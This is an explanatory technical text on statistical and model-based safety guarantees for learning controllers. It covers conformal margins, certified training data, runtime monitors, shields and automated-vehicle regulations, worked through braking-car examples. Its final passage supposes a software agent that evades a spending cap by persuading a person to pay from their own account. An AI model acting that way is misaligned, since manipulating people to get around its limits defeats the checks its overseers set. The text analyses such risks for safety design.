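Counting failures uses only one bit from each trial. Conformal prediction uses the size of a model's errors, so it can turn an inaccurate model into one with a safety margin. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a model to one set of recordings, and then leave it unchanged.
2. Set aside N other recordings that had no influence on the fit, called the calibration set.
3. Measure the model's prediction error on each of them.
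4. Sort the errors and take the k-th smallest as the margin q, where k is (1 − δ)(N + 1), rounded up.

The error on a new recording is then at most q with probability at least 1 − δ. This follows from ranking the errors, as it did for the range fitted to five recorded stops. The new error is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks, provided the new recording is exchangeable with the others, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the joint probabilities.

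With 99 calibration stops and δ = 0.05, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.6 m/s² and the model predicts a deceleration of 8 m/s², the filter plans for 7.4 m/s² and, at a speed of 20 m/s, takes over when 27 m remain. The model can be a neural network that nobody understands, because a bad model only makes the margin wider.

The method still needs data. When N is below (1 − δ)/δ, k exceeds N and the margin is infinite. A finite margin requires at least 19 calibration runs for a 5% failure probability, and 999,999 for one in a million. That is about a third of what the rule of three requires, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over calibration sets.

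### From a margin on errors to a margin on safety

Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, use conformal prediction to keep a system safe when its true dynamics f are unknown. They learn an approximate model f̂ and define the error of a run as the largest gap between f and f̂ during the run. Because each whole run counts as one sample, the conformal bound on this error holds at every moment of a new run simultaneously, with a chosen probability.

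Safety then depends on a control barrier function h, which, like the barrier certificate in CRABS, is at least zero inside the safe set. With x for the state, ∇h for the gradient of h and γ for a positive constant, the controller may take only actions u that satisfy:

∇h · f̂(x, u) − ‖∇h‖ q ≥ −γ h(x)

The first term is the model's predicted rate of change of h. The second subtracts the most that an error of size q could reduce that rate. The condition lets h decrease, but more slowly as it approaches zero. If the model's error stays within q, h is never less than h(0)e^(−γt), and the system stays in the safe set.

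One of their examples is a simulated car following another that drives at a constant 15 m/s. The safe set requires a gap z, in metres, of at least one second's travel, so h = z − v. They chose γ = 2, runs of five seconds and δ = 0.05, and found q = 0.102. If the learned equations are close to the true ones, the condition for an acceleration a is roughly:

(15 − v) − a + 2(z − v) ≥ 0.14

At 20 m/s with a gap of 25 m, the car may still accelerate at up to 4.9 m/s². At 22 m it must brake at 1.14 m/s² or more, compared with 1.0 m/s² without a margin for model error. In simulations from 30 starting states, the controller with the margin kept the car in the safe set, and the one without it did not. The simulations are a useful illustration, but 30 runs without a failure only put the failure probability below about 10%, so they don't confirm the 5% in the theorem.

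The theorem states that the system stays in the safe set for the whole period from 0 to T with probability at least 1 − δ. Hsu and Tsukamoto treat the training data, and therefore the model, as fixed, and take the probability over the calibration set and the new run together. As with the average bound for conformant models, coverage can fall below 1 − δ for a particular calibration set. According to the distribution they give, with 99 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, the true coverage is below 95% for about 44% of possible calibration sets and below 90% for about 2.5%. An engineer who draws one of these sets will have the same margin, and the same excess risk, in every later run. The theorem also covers only a single run of length T, here five seconds.

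The hardest condition to meet is exchangeability. Engineers record the calibration runs before they know q, but the controller's actions depend on q. The controller may therefore steer the system into states that the earlier runs seldom reached, where the model could be less accurate. Hsu and Tsukamoto still assume that the errors are exchangeable. They mention a weighted version that allows the new run to differ from the calibration runs, but it lowers coverage and requires the engineer to know how large the difference is. Adaptive versions adjust the margin during operation. Hsu and Tsukamoto also assume that an action satisfying the condition always exists and that the calibration data contain no noise. When a neural network supplies h and meets the condition only approximately, the theorem no longer applies. The engineer then needs a second calibration for the violations, which guarantees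 safety only if the violations are small enough.

### A certificate for the training data

An agent can also learn offline, from recordings alone. For this case, *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) gives a statistical guarantee about the training data. Its method learns to score recorded episodes for safety from comparisons in which a labeller says which of two short clips is safer. It then keeps the episodes that score above a threshold and trains a policy to imitate them.

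To choose the threshold, the method draws 200 episodes at random from the whole pool, and the labeller says of each whether its total cost exceeded a budget. It first tests the strictest threshold, which keeps the top 15% of episodes, so about 30 of the 200 labelled ones fall inside. The target in the main experiments is an unsafe fraction α of at most 25%. If the true fraction were higher than that, 4 or fewer unsafe episodes among the 30 would turn up less than 10% of the time, so the selection passes with 4 and fails with 5. After a pass, the method tries the next, looser threshold, and it stops at the first failure. If the strictest threshold fails, it issues no certificate. Haroon and Fleming prove that:

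P(the method issues a certificate and the unsafe fraction exceeds α) ≤ δ

The only randomness is in which 200 episodes the method draws, and δ is 0.1. The bound limits the probability that the method issues a certificate and that certificate is wrong, so it doesn't mean that 90% of issued certificates are correct. On one simulated running task, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated draws, and all of those certificates were wrong. On a navigation task, it issued one in 65% of draws, and 7% of those certificates were wrong. A reader should therefore ask how often the method would issue a certificate across repeated draws from the same data.

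The bound weakens quickly if the policy imitates some of the selected episodes more than others, for example those with a high reward. When the weights range from e^(−κ) to e^κ, an unsafe episode can count up to e^(2κ) times as much as a safe one, and the bound on the unsafe share rises from α to:

e^(2κ)α / (e^(2κ)α + 1 − α)

For α = 0.25, this is 48% at κ = 0.5, 71% at κ = 1 and 95% at κ = 2. Certifying the reweighted data directly at κ = 2 would take about 6,700 labels instead of 200. In the experiments, reweighted policies nearly always stayed within the budget when the selection met its target. Haroon and Fleming say the guarantee does not imply this result, which they call an empirical property of those selections.

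The paper also separates the safety of the data from the safety of the policy in its main results. The trained policies kept their average cost within the budget on 12 of 15 tasks, but the method had certified the data on only four. The paper reports the policies' cost without bounding it, because safe data don't guarantee a safe policy. A comparison method imitated only episodes within the budget, so the unsafe fraction of its data was zero, yet it still exceeded the budget on 3 of 20 tasks. On another task, with a budget of 25, three of five training runs gave policies with average costs between 5 and 7, and the other two gave 28 and 59. Statistics about the selected data would have been little help in identifying the bad runs in advance.

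To certify a policy, they had to run it. Because a finished policy no longer changes, new episodes are independent trials and standard statistical bounds apply. Using 2,000 new episodes per policy, they certified that the average cost was within the budget for all five training runs on ten of the 15 tasks. This guarantee is more useful to anyone about to deploy the policy, but it requires running an uncertified policy thousands of times, which may be what the engineer chose offline learning to avoid. It also bounds only the average cost, and even policies trained on fully labelled safe data went over the budget in about a quarter of episodes.

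### Assumptions about sampling instead of physics

Statistical certificates are mathematically sound, but they assume that the future will resemble the sample. For a system that has been safe so far, a sceptic could object that this is close to assuming the conclusion. A safety proof based on a model also rests on an assumption, that the model matches the real system well enough. A statistical certificate can use data from the real system instead, but those data describe only its past. The choice between them depends on which assumption is easier to defend in a given case.

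The sampling assumption is easiest to defend when someone can make it true. Haroon and Fleming's certificate covers a fixed pool of recordings, and a random number generator chooses which ones to label, so it needs no assumption about future recordings. The labels must be correct, and in their experiments the benchmark's own cost function supplied them. The assumption is also easy to defend for a robot that packs bags of sweets on one production line with a fixed policy. Nobody has a trustworthy model of a soft bag, but an engineer can test the robot on bags drawn at random from several weeks of production, and next week's bags will probably be much the same.

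For a car on public roads, a physical limit often supports a safety guarantee better than a statistical certificate does. If the car can brake at 5 m/s² or more on every road where it may drive, that limit holds no matter how often it rains, whereas a certificate based on a sample of stops depends on the share of wet ones. An agent that keeps learning, or people who adapt to it, will also break the assumption that the sample represents future stops, even if no one chooses to change the conditions.

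Conditions missing from the sample matter more when the certified failure probability is very low. Suppose that one future run in 1,000 takes place in such conditions, and that all of those runs could fail. The actual failure probability could then be as high as 5.1% if the certified probability is 5%, and about one in 1,000 if it is one in a million.

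## Checking the assumptions during operation

A car in daily use measures its braking at every stop, so it can collect evidence about conditions the engineer didn't test. A runtime monitor is a program that compares such measurements with the model used in the safety proof while the system is running. If the measurements don't fit the model, the proof no longer applies, and the system can switch to a fallback policy or a more cautious model.

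### One impossible transition is enough

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives runtime monitors automatically from a verified model and proves each one correct. One check runs before each action and tests whether the model permits it, and another runs afterwards and tests whether the new sensor readings are consistent with the model. As long as both checks pass, the safety proof applies to the current run. If either fails, the system has done something the model rules out, and the fallback takes over.

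For the braking car, let v be the speed before a step of length Δt under full braking and v′ the speed after it. The check on speed is

v − v′ = 8Δt, for the model with exactly 8 m/s²

5Δt ≤ v − v′ ≤ 9Δt, for the crude model

On the wet road that allows only 6 m/s², the car's speed falls from 20 to 19.4 m/s in the first 0.1 seconds. The exact model predicts 19.2 m/s, so the monitor detects the error after a single step. By then the car is 23 m from the obstacle and needs 31.4 m to stop. It was already too close when it started braking 25 m away, so it still hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. The monitor could not have raised the alarm earlier, because a car that holds its speed produces no data about its brakes.

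Sensor noise delays the alarm further. If each speed reading may be off by 0.5 m/s, the measured change in speed may be off by 1 m/s. It can then take one second of braking to tell a deceleration of 6 m/s² from one of 8 m/s² with certainty, and the car covers 17 m in that time.

Mitsch and Platzer ask how much margin a system needs for its fallback to start early enough. They can answer only by assuming a limit on how far the real system departs from the model. Without that limit, the fallback is only a best effort. For the car, the limit might be that braking never drops below 6 m/s², so the fallback has to start with at least 33.3 m left. Monitoring therefore still requires a lower bound on braking, and is more useful for narrowing the range of possible values while the car has room to react. If the car brakes fully for about a second, starting with 60 m left, even these noisy readings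 can distinguish 6 m/s² from 8 m/s², with about 43 m remaining.

### Evidence against a probability

A model that assigns probabilities is harder to falsify, because most observations are possible under it. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm at once if it observes an outcome that is impossible under the model. Otherwise, the monitor accumulates evidence by betting against the model. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and may place any bet that would not gain on average if the model were right. It raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. If the model is right, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/20, however long the run lasts.

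Suppose the model predicts that at most one stop in 1,000 ends in a skid, but the true rate is one in 100. A suitable bet multiplies the stake by 10 after a skid and by about 0.991 after any other stop. Under the model, the average multiplier is at most 0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 ≈ 1. At the true rate, the stake tends to grow, typically reaching 20 times its starting value after about 210 stops, including about two skids. Choosing this bet requires the true rate, which is unknown in practice, so Kurečka and colleagues average the results of 300 different bets.

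A monitor's ability to detect a mismatch with the model also depends on which data it uses. In one example, an agent moves left or right along a line, and the model gives each move a success probability of 0.75, give or take 0.1. An unmodelled wind raises the probability to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left. If the agent moves in both directions equally often, 75% of its moves succeed overall, so a monitor that only counts successes misses the mismatch. A monitor that also uses the agent's position can detect the drift. In experiments with such winds, adding position nearly doubled the number of runs in which the monitor detected the mismatch.

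False alarms stayed below 5% across all the researchers' benchmarks. They also built an ideal monitor that knew the true probabilities. Their general-purpose monitor missed 5.0% of the runs in which the ideal monitor raised an alarm within 10,000 steps, and two earlier designs missed 15.8% and 21.5%. The 5% limit on false alarms does not limit these misses. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies a similar test to a learned safety certificate and ends the episode when the evidence against the certificate passes a threshold.

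A clean record from any such monitor describes only the past. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that estimates how well a model has predicted each next state, and states that without assumptions about the environment, the monitor can assess the model only "thus far".

### Keeping several models

Falsifying a model is more useful if another is ready to replace it. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof. They produce the candidates with "verification-preserving model updates", which change a model and its proof together so that the new model also has a computer-checked proof. One update replaces the symbol for maximum braking with a measured value. Another adds a disturbance to the equations of motion and widens the controller's margins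 to match, and a third makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle. Updating proofs takes a lot of computation, so engineers would normally do it before the system goes into use.

While the system runs, the learning algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Discard every candidate that cannot explain the last observed transition.
2. Find the actions that all remaining candidates classify as safe.
3. Let the agent choose among those actions, and learn from the result.

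Suppose the car has three candidate models, with full braking of 8, 6 and 5 m/s². At 20 m/s it must plan for the weakest brakes and start braking at 40 m. If a short brake test at 60 m shows a deceleration of 6 m/s², the algorithm discards the other two candidates, and the car can wait until 33.3 m. A variant of the algorithm sometimes forces such a test by requiring a safe action for which the candidates predict different results. Fulton and Platzer prove that this eventually eliminates every wrong candidate, provided that in every state some safe action distinguishes it from the right one.

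The safety theorem states that the system never enters an unsafe state if one of the initial candidates is accurate. The proof is also by induction. An accurate candidate is consistent with every observation, so the algorithm never discards it. Every action the agent takes is safe according to all remaining candidates, including the accurate one, so the accurate candidate's proof covers the action. The theorem also assumes that such an action always exists. There may be no such action if one candidate requires hard braking and another predicts that hard braking will cause a rear-end collision.

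The safety guarantee depends on the accurate candidate being in the set. If the road allows braking at only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop, and its plan to brake at 40 m fails. The first hard braking contradicts all three candidates and leaves the set empty. The published algorithm allows any action that every remaining candidate classifies as safe. Taken literally, this rule would allow every action once no candidates remain, so the algorithm would stop restricting the agent just when no proof applies. An engineer has to add a rule that an empty set triggers the fallback.

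The accurate candidate must also stay accurate. If the car discards the 6 m/s² model on dry asphalt and then reaches a wet stretch, it no longer has the model it needs. Fulton and Platzer handle a related case by restoring the full set whenever the agent finishes one subtask and begins another. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the same burden of proof for a vehicle that cannot tell whether an object is a bicycle or a pedestrian. The vehicle can keep both possibilities open and act safely under each, but its designers must show with sufficient confidence that one of them is correct.

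Fulton and Platzer tested their method in two simulations. In the first, a car with adaptive cruise control followed another car, and an unknown factor that changed only between episodes multiplied their relative acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no safety violations. It had 204 fewer crashes and earned much more reward than an earlier method that has no guarantee when its model is wrong. In the second, a car crossed an intersection and then approached a crosswalk, where a pedestrian might step out or keep walking along the pavement. The results confirm that the method works when the correct model is among the candidates, but they don't show what happens when it is missing, which is the more likely problem on a real road.

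### A check during flight

Fulton and Platzer fix their candidate models before the run begins, while Fisac and colleagues learn how large their model's errors are as the system operates. Their quadrotor model includes a disturbance, which is an unexplained vertical acceleration that depends on height and speed. A Gaussian process estimates the disturbance from the difference between measured and predicted motion, and the safety analysis uses the 95% interval in each state as the bound on the disturbance.

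Recomputing the safe set took about two seconds, so the system also runs a faster check between updates. This check uses the latest measurements to recalculate the probability that the disturbance in the current state is within the bound. If this probability falls below a chosen threshold, the safe policy takes over, even if the drone is well inside the safe set.

Intervening early can preserve a guarantee when part of the model is wrong. In the braking car example, the safety value V is the gap that would remain after full braking. Suppose V is now 15 m, and the brakes achieve the assumed deceleration in every state where V is exactly 10 m. Full braking then keeps V from falling below 10 m, even if the model is wrong closer to the obstacle. Fisac and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but calculating the probability that its condition holds was too slow for use in flight,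 so the flights used only the check on the current state. That check guarantees only that, with at least the calculated probability, the safe policy keeps V from falling at that moment.

In the flight where a model fitted to 10 seconds of data had given too tight a bound, the check kept the drone from descending until a model fitted to 20 seconds of data replaced the first one. In the fan test, the fan stood on the floor, pointing sideways and slightly upwards, and the researchers switched it on about 45 seconds into the flight. The check soon detected a mismatch near the floor, and the safe policy took the drone out of the airflow. The drone stayed out for the rest of the flight, although its target path led back in. Without the check, the drone had hit the ground repeatedly.

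This is good evidence that a simple check can help outside the conditions its theory covers. The theory treats the disturbance as a fixed function of height and speed, and a fan that starts in mid-flight breaks that assumption. The test was also favourable because the airflow grew stronger as the drone descended, so the mismatch appeared before the drone reached the floor, and because there was clear air above to retreat to.

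### A filter that adapts to its own errors

A learned safety filter can compare its estimates with what happens next, even though it has no equations to falsify. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) does this for filters that work from camera images. As before, Q(s, u) is a network's estimate of how far from failure the system will stay if it takes action u. One step later, the filter computes a revised estimate R from the new image. If Q was higher than R, Q was too optimistic, and the filter records the difference.

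The recorded differences determine a margin q, as in conformal prediction. With g(s) for the current distance to the nearest hazard, γ for the discount factor and ε for a small positive threshold, the agent keeps control only if:

Q(s, u) ≥ q + γε + (1 − γ) g(s)

Otherwise a learned safe policy takes over. The margin is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of the recorded differences, so a smaller αₜ makes the filter more cautious. After each step, αₜ changes according to whether the latest difference exceeded the margin (errₜ = 1) or not (errₜ = 0):

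αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + 0.05 (α − errₜ)

Here α is the error rate the designer will accept. With α = 0.2, each error lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each step without an error raises it by 0.01. Starting from 0.2, five errors in a row bring αₜ to zero, and the filter then switches to the safe policy regardless of the value of Q. At ten decisions a second, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 10 m during those five errors.

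The theorem bounds the error rate over a long run. If αₜ starts at 0.2, at most 21.7% of the first 1,000 steps can be errors, and the limit approaches 20% as the run continues. This holds even if conditions change, because the margin keeps adapting. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft safety guarantee. It is weak partly because it limits only the average error rate, so errors can cluster just before an obstacle. It is also weak because an "error" is only a disagreement between two estimates from the same network. If the network cannot distinguish wet roads from dry ones, both estimates can be wrong by the same amount, and the filter records no error.

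They tested the filter on the simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, in 25 runs of 1,000 steps for each method:

| Method | Steps rated unsafe per run | Goals reached per run |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter clearly improved on the fixed threshold and reduced task performance only slightly more. However, the learned network decided which steps counted as unsafe, so the table does not show how many collisions occurred. With either kind of filter, the safe policy was in control more than 40% of the time and the car reached far fewer goals. Huriot and colleagues also say that their method only decides when to hand over to the safe policy and does not certify that policy.

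### Hazards that give no warning

Every method described here works only if the mismatch shows up in the measurements while a safe response is still possible. Suppose the car tests its brakes at 60 m on dry asphalt and measures 8 m/s², but the last 25 m before the obstacle are covered in ice. No measurement contradicts the model until the car is on the ice. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends giving every monitored condition a required response and a deadline for it. It also suggests watching for gradual changes, such as a safety filter that intervenes increasingly often, which can reveal a shrinking margin before anything fails. Neither recommendation helps with the ice. To handle that, the car needs either a sensor that can recognise ice from a distance or a lower speed.

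Monitors also depend on the same sensors as the rest of the system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a monitor is valid only if the system correctly translates the physical situation into the events the monitor checks. If a car's camera misses an obstacle, the car's motion matches the model's prediction for an empty road until the collision.

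### What the system does after the alarm

An alarm is useful only if the system can then do something safe. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) gives stopping as an example of how a robot can respond when its monitor detects a deviation from the model. A stationary robot will not drive into anything, whatever was wrong with the model of its motion, and neither will a car that has stopped on level ground, although another vehicle may still hit it. But the car needs its brakes to stop, and the monitor may have just detected that they are weaker than expected, so it helps to slow down at the first sign of trouble. With brakes that manage only 6 m/s², the car needs 33.3 m to stop from 20 m/s but only 8.3 m from 10 m/s.

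A fixed-wing aircraft must keep moving to generate lift, so its fallback has to be another manoeuvre, such as circling at a safe height or diverting to the nearest runway. At 60 m/s, it covers 3.6 km every minute of the manoeuvre, and it can continue only while it has fuel. A quadrotor can hover in place, but only until its battery runs out.

The aircraft's fallback also depends more heavily on a model than the car's does. If ice on the wings caused the alarm, the same ice raises the minimum speed at which the wings produce enough lift, so a turn that was safe according to the original model may now cause a stall. Before the flight, engineers would have to prove the fallback safe using a model that covers iced wings. For the car, they need a lower bound on braking and a safe place to stop.

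## When it is reasonable to rely on a model

Monitors and fallbacks reduce what an engineer has to know about a system in advance, but they still require a model. Even an emergency stop depends on a lower bound on braking. Researchers disagree about how often a good enough model is available.

According to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, existing shields typically assume knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics, "a requirement that is seldom met in practice". Wabersich and colleagues write that high-fidelity models take a lot of time to derive and verify, and that missing safety certificates often keep new designs inside research environments. Krasowski and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that a proof needs only an abstract model of whatever affects safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes the same argument.

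### An abstract model still takes knowledge

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. *Robust Shielding* is mainly concerned with exact transition probabilities, and its own method learns only those that matter for safety. An engineer may not know how likely a skid is on a given road but still know that the brakes can decelerate the car at 5 m/s² or more on every road where it will drive, which is enough for a hard guarantee.

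Krasowski and colleagues recommend probabilistic methods when an engineer can't put limits on modelling errors, measurement errors and disturbances. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a shortage of data for estimating probabilities as a reason to use a worst-case model instead. An engineer who has neither the limits nor the data can't follow either recommendation.

An abstract model is easier to compute with than a detailed one, but someone has to understand the system well enough to justify each omission. For example, a delivery drone's safety model can omit temperature if the only failure is a collision. But *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also mentions a drone that should not drain its battery before it arrives. Batteries deliver less energy in the cold, so temperature matters if the failure set includes a crash caused by a flat battery.

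The cost of modelling matters less for products made in large numbers. Hsu and colleagues note that the uncertainty model used for safety can differ from the one used for performance, so a manufacturer can keep one safety model while the agent learns many tasks, and spread its cost over a fleet. A laboratory that fits a new gripper to its robot every week has to redo the modelling each time. A better model does not always give the agent more freedom. Wabersich and colleagues applied a simple switching filter to a pendulum whose equations they knew exactly, and its safe set still covered only a small part of the permitted angles and speeds because they had constructed the set in a simple way.

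Hsu and colleagues answered the charge of seeking "absolute safety" by saying that a guarantee only states the conditions under which failure is excluded. Its practical value depends on how often those conditions hold and whether anyone can tell when they don't. Suppose braking falls below the assumed 5 m/s² in one stop out of 1,000. If the car can recognise the roads where this happens and avoid them, the guarantee is still useful. If it can't, the manufacturer can promise only that at least 999 stops in 1,000 are safe, and only if someone has measured how often braking falls short.

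### Benchmarks that supply their own model

Experiments rarely test whether a good model is available, because many benchmarks provide one. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a software library that adds shields to standard reinforcement-learning programs. They write that constructing faithful models "remains a formidable challenge". To make shields easy to try, they provide small gridworlds with slippery tiles and hostile opponents. The software generates the shield's model from the gridworld, so the two are "aligned by construction".

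In one gridworld, the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava and has a 10% chance of slipping. Shields that limited the risk to 1% or 0.1% kept the number of falls small and led to high rewards early in training, while an unshielded agent kept falling into the lava throughout training. In another gridworld, a shield that assumed the worst about an opponent let the agent reach its goal without being caught. An unshielded agent failed to learn this.

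These experiments show that the software works and that shields can help an agent learn, but they can't show what happens when the model is wrong. Changing the gridworld after generating the model would be a simple way to test this. If a route is fatal only when the agent slips twice in a row, and the chance of a slip in the model is 10%, the estimated risk is 1% and the shield allows the route. If the actual chance of a slip then doubles to 20%, the true risk rises to 4%, but the shield still uses the old model and keeps allowing the route. The experiments in *Robust Shielding* have a similar limitation, because the researchers took the shield's samples from a simulator of the same environment in which they then tested the agent.

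Outside such benchmarks, users of the library have to write the model themselves, along with a function that translates sensor readings into the model's states. That function can introduce errors too. If it rounds the braking car's distance to the nearest metre, a car 24.6 m from the obstacle appears to be at 25 m, where it could still stop from 20 m/s, but it would actually hit the obstacle at 2.5 m/s. The function therefore has to round distances down and round speeds up.

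### From a robot cell to a public road

An industrial arm in a fenced cell is close to the ideal case for relying on a model. Its motors have limited torque, its joints have fixed ranges, and its brakes can hold it still. Engineers can measure most of the rest, but they have to repeat the measurements for each new controller, as the arm that became unstable in Liu and colleagues' experiments shows. Many cells also have a separate safety circuit that stops the arm when someone opens the gate, whatever the learned policy is doing.

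Without a fence, the person is the least predictable part of the system, but the proof assumes only a maximum speed for them. Suppose a person approaches at no more than 2 m/s, the tool moves at no more than 1 m/s, and the arm can stop within half a second. If the arm starts braking when the person is 1.5 m from the tool, it will stop before they touch. The person may still walk into the stationary arm, which passive safety allows. The proof doesn't cover a sensor that fails to detect the person, or a part that flies out of the gripper.

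A car park is almost as favourable. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026) set technical rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its direction of travel. The rules prepare for lifting an annual limit of 1,500 registrations per type of driverless vehicle, starting with automated valet parking.

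At such speeds, even a very pessimistic model is practical. If the brakes achieve only 2 m/s², as on ice, the car stops from 30 km/h in about 17 m, compared with 100 m from 20 m/s (72 km/h). Braking alone still can't satisfy the ban on collisions, since a child may step out from behind a pillar. If the child could appear 2 m ahead, the brakes achieve 5 m/s² and the car takes 0.2 seconds to respond, it can drive no faster than about 13 km/h. Under the regulation, the manufacturer specifies the maximum speed, the safety distance and the smallest road user that the car can detect. The guarantee then depends heavily on detection, and the official tests place an object of that minimum size behind curves and at both ends of ramps.

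On a public road, the car is faster and other drivers have more ways to cause a collision. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which covers fully automated vehicles in general, therefore requires less. If another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision only up to a certain level of difficulty, and the tests deliberately include cases in which no car could avoid one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly concedes that drones may be unable to rule out a collision with aircraft that behave very irregularly. A shield can plan for one hostile drone, but assuming that every aircraft in dense traffic is hostile could leave no safe action.

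The 2022 regulation also includes a test for excessive caution. A car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. A filter that treats every unfamiliar object as an obstacle would fail this test, so the car has to identify the object, and a model of braking can't help with that.

Deployed systems make up for these gaps by limiting where they operate and by measuring the results. The regulation covers vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs and in car parks. It defines "unreasonable risk" as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable situations. Crash records like Waymo's are suitable evidence for this comparison of rates. A proof can still support part of the case, for example by showing that the car keeps a safe following distance as long as the car in front brakes no harder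 than a stated limit.

### What regulators ask of a simulator

Rare events may not occur at all during road tests, so manufacturers also submit results from simulators. The 2022 regulation sets out how to assess whether a simulator is credible. It names five properties: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Among other things, the manufacturer has to:

1. State the simulator's purpose, assumptions and limits, and justify how far its results may differ from reality.
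2. Check the code for errors and estimate the size of numerical errors.
3. Vary the parameters to find out which ones affect the results most.
4. Compare simulated and real results in scenarios that cover as much of the operating conditions as possible.
5. Estimate the uncertainty in the data, the parameters and the structure of the model, calculate its effect on the results, and add suitable safety margins.

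The manufacturer collects the evidence in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority reviews it and may carry out physical tests. The depth of the assessment depends on how badly an error could hurt someone and how much the simulated results influence the driving system.

These requirements are demanding, and the last one resembles building a conformant model. But it concerns how closely the simulator matches real results on chosen measures, whereas a safety proof needs a model whose possible behaviours include every real result. Suppose an engineer records 100 stops with an average deceleration of 8 m/s², and the simulator also averages 8, with a range from 7 to 9. If three of the real stops reached only 6.5 m/s², the simulator could still pass a test based on averages, but it could not support a hard guarantee because those stops fall outside its range. The regulation sets no numerical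 threshold for accuracy, so much depends on the measures and tolerances that the manufacturer chooses and the authority accepts.

The regulation also requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs "in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". No finite set of scenarios can show this without a further assumption, such as a limit on how quickly the simulator's error changes between scenarios. There is a partial check after approval, when manufacturers must report every year on how their vehicles perform in traffic and show that the results are consistent with the earlier assessment. The reports must include any driving outside the intended operating conditions.

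The March 2026 amendment left the credibility rules unchanged, and similar rules now exist at the global level. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) reports that the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted a framework for automated driving on 24 June 2026. It includes Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a UN regulation that GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists as No. 185. According to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026), virtual test tools must meet "strict credibility criteria", and automated driving must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

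UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, while an official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* expected January 2027. The two dates may refer to different parts of the framework.

According to meeting records published by GlobalAutoRegs, the draft rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe) and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests, so approval will not amount to a proof. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* reports that a May 2026 workshop on virtual testing listed uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points that still required agreement. Anyone reading an approval that cites simulation should therefore ask what safety margin was used and why.

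### Walking robots and soft objects

Engineers often train walking robots in simulators that randomly vary friction, weight and motor strength. The resulting policy may cope with a wide range of ground, but random variation doesn't establish that the simulator covers every condition the robot could meet on real ground. Contact is especially hard to predict. If a foot lands a centimetre higher than expected, it touches down earlier, which changes the forces on the body and the timing of the next step. The robot also can't just freeze mid-stride. It may be able to crouch or lie down, but proving that it can do so safely also requires a model of contact.

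For many uses, an engineer can avoid this problem by choosing a different failure set. A robot that falls over in an empty warehouse damages mainly itself, and ordinary trials may be enough to show that this is rare. The severe failure is falling on a person, and the physics needed to prevent that is much simpler than the physics of walking. If a robot falls while moving at 1.5 m/s on level ground, with a friction coefficient of at least 0.3, it slides at most about 0.4 m. If it is 1 m long, keeping it 2 m from people leaves some room for tumbling. The engineer can justify this distance without a model of how the robot walks, but the robot still has to detect people and lie down before they come too close. The calculation also assumes level ground, so it does not hold at the top of a staircase.

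The same approach works for robots that handle soft or loose objects. Nobody has a conformant model of an open bag of Skittles, but the arm that holds it has limits on force, speed and reach. An engineer could prove that the arm never leaves its workspace and never exceeds a stated force, and use trials to estimate how often it spills. These claims should be separate, because a proof about the workspace would not have prevented any of the spills in Nakamura and colleagues' hardware trial. Stopping is also less useful here than for a car, since an arm that freezes while the bag is tipped will keep spilling.

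### Software agents and the dispute about world models

An agent that acts only through software can be easier to bound than a robot, because people wrote the rules of its environment. If a payment system rejects any transfer that would take the agent's spending above 100 euros a day, a simple model is enough to show that the agent won't spend more. The proof doesn't have to cover the agent's reasoning, though it assumes that the payment system has no bugs and that the agent can't use another account. Similar limits can cover which files the agent may change and which computers it may contact. Restoring a backup can undo some mistakes, but not the effects of a message that someone has already read.

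Such bounds are not enough when an agent is allowed to write to people, because it could persuade one of them to make the payment from their own account. Under a model that includes every possible human response, this could happen after almost any message, so a filter built on that model would have to block almost all messages. A narrower model needs assumptions about how people react, which physical limits can't justify.

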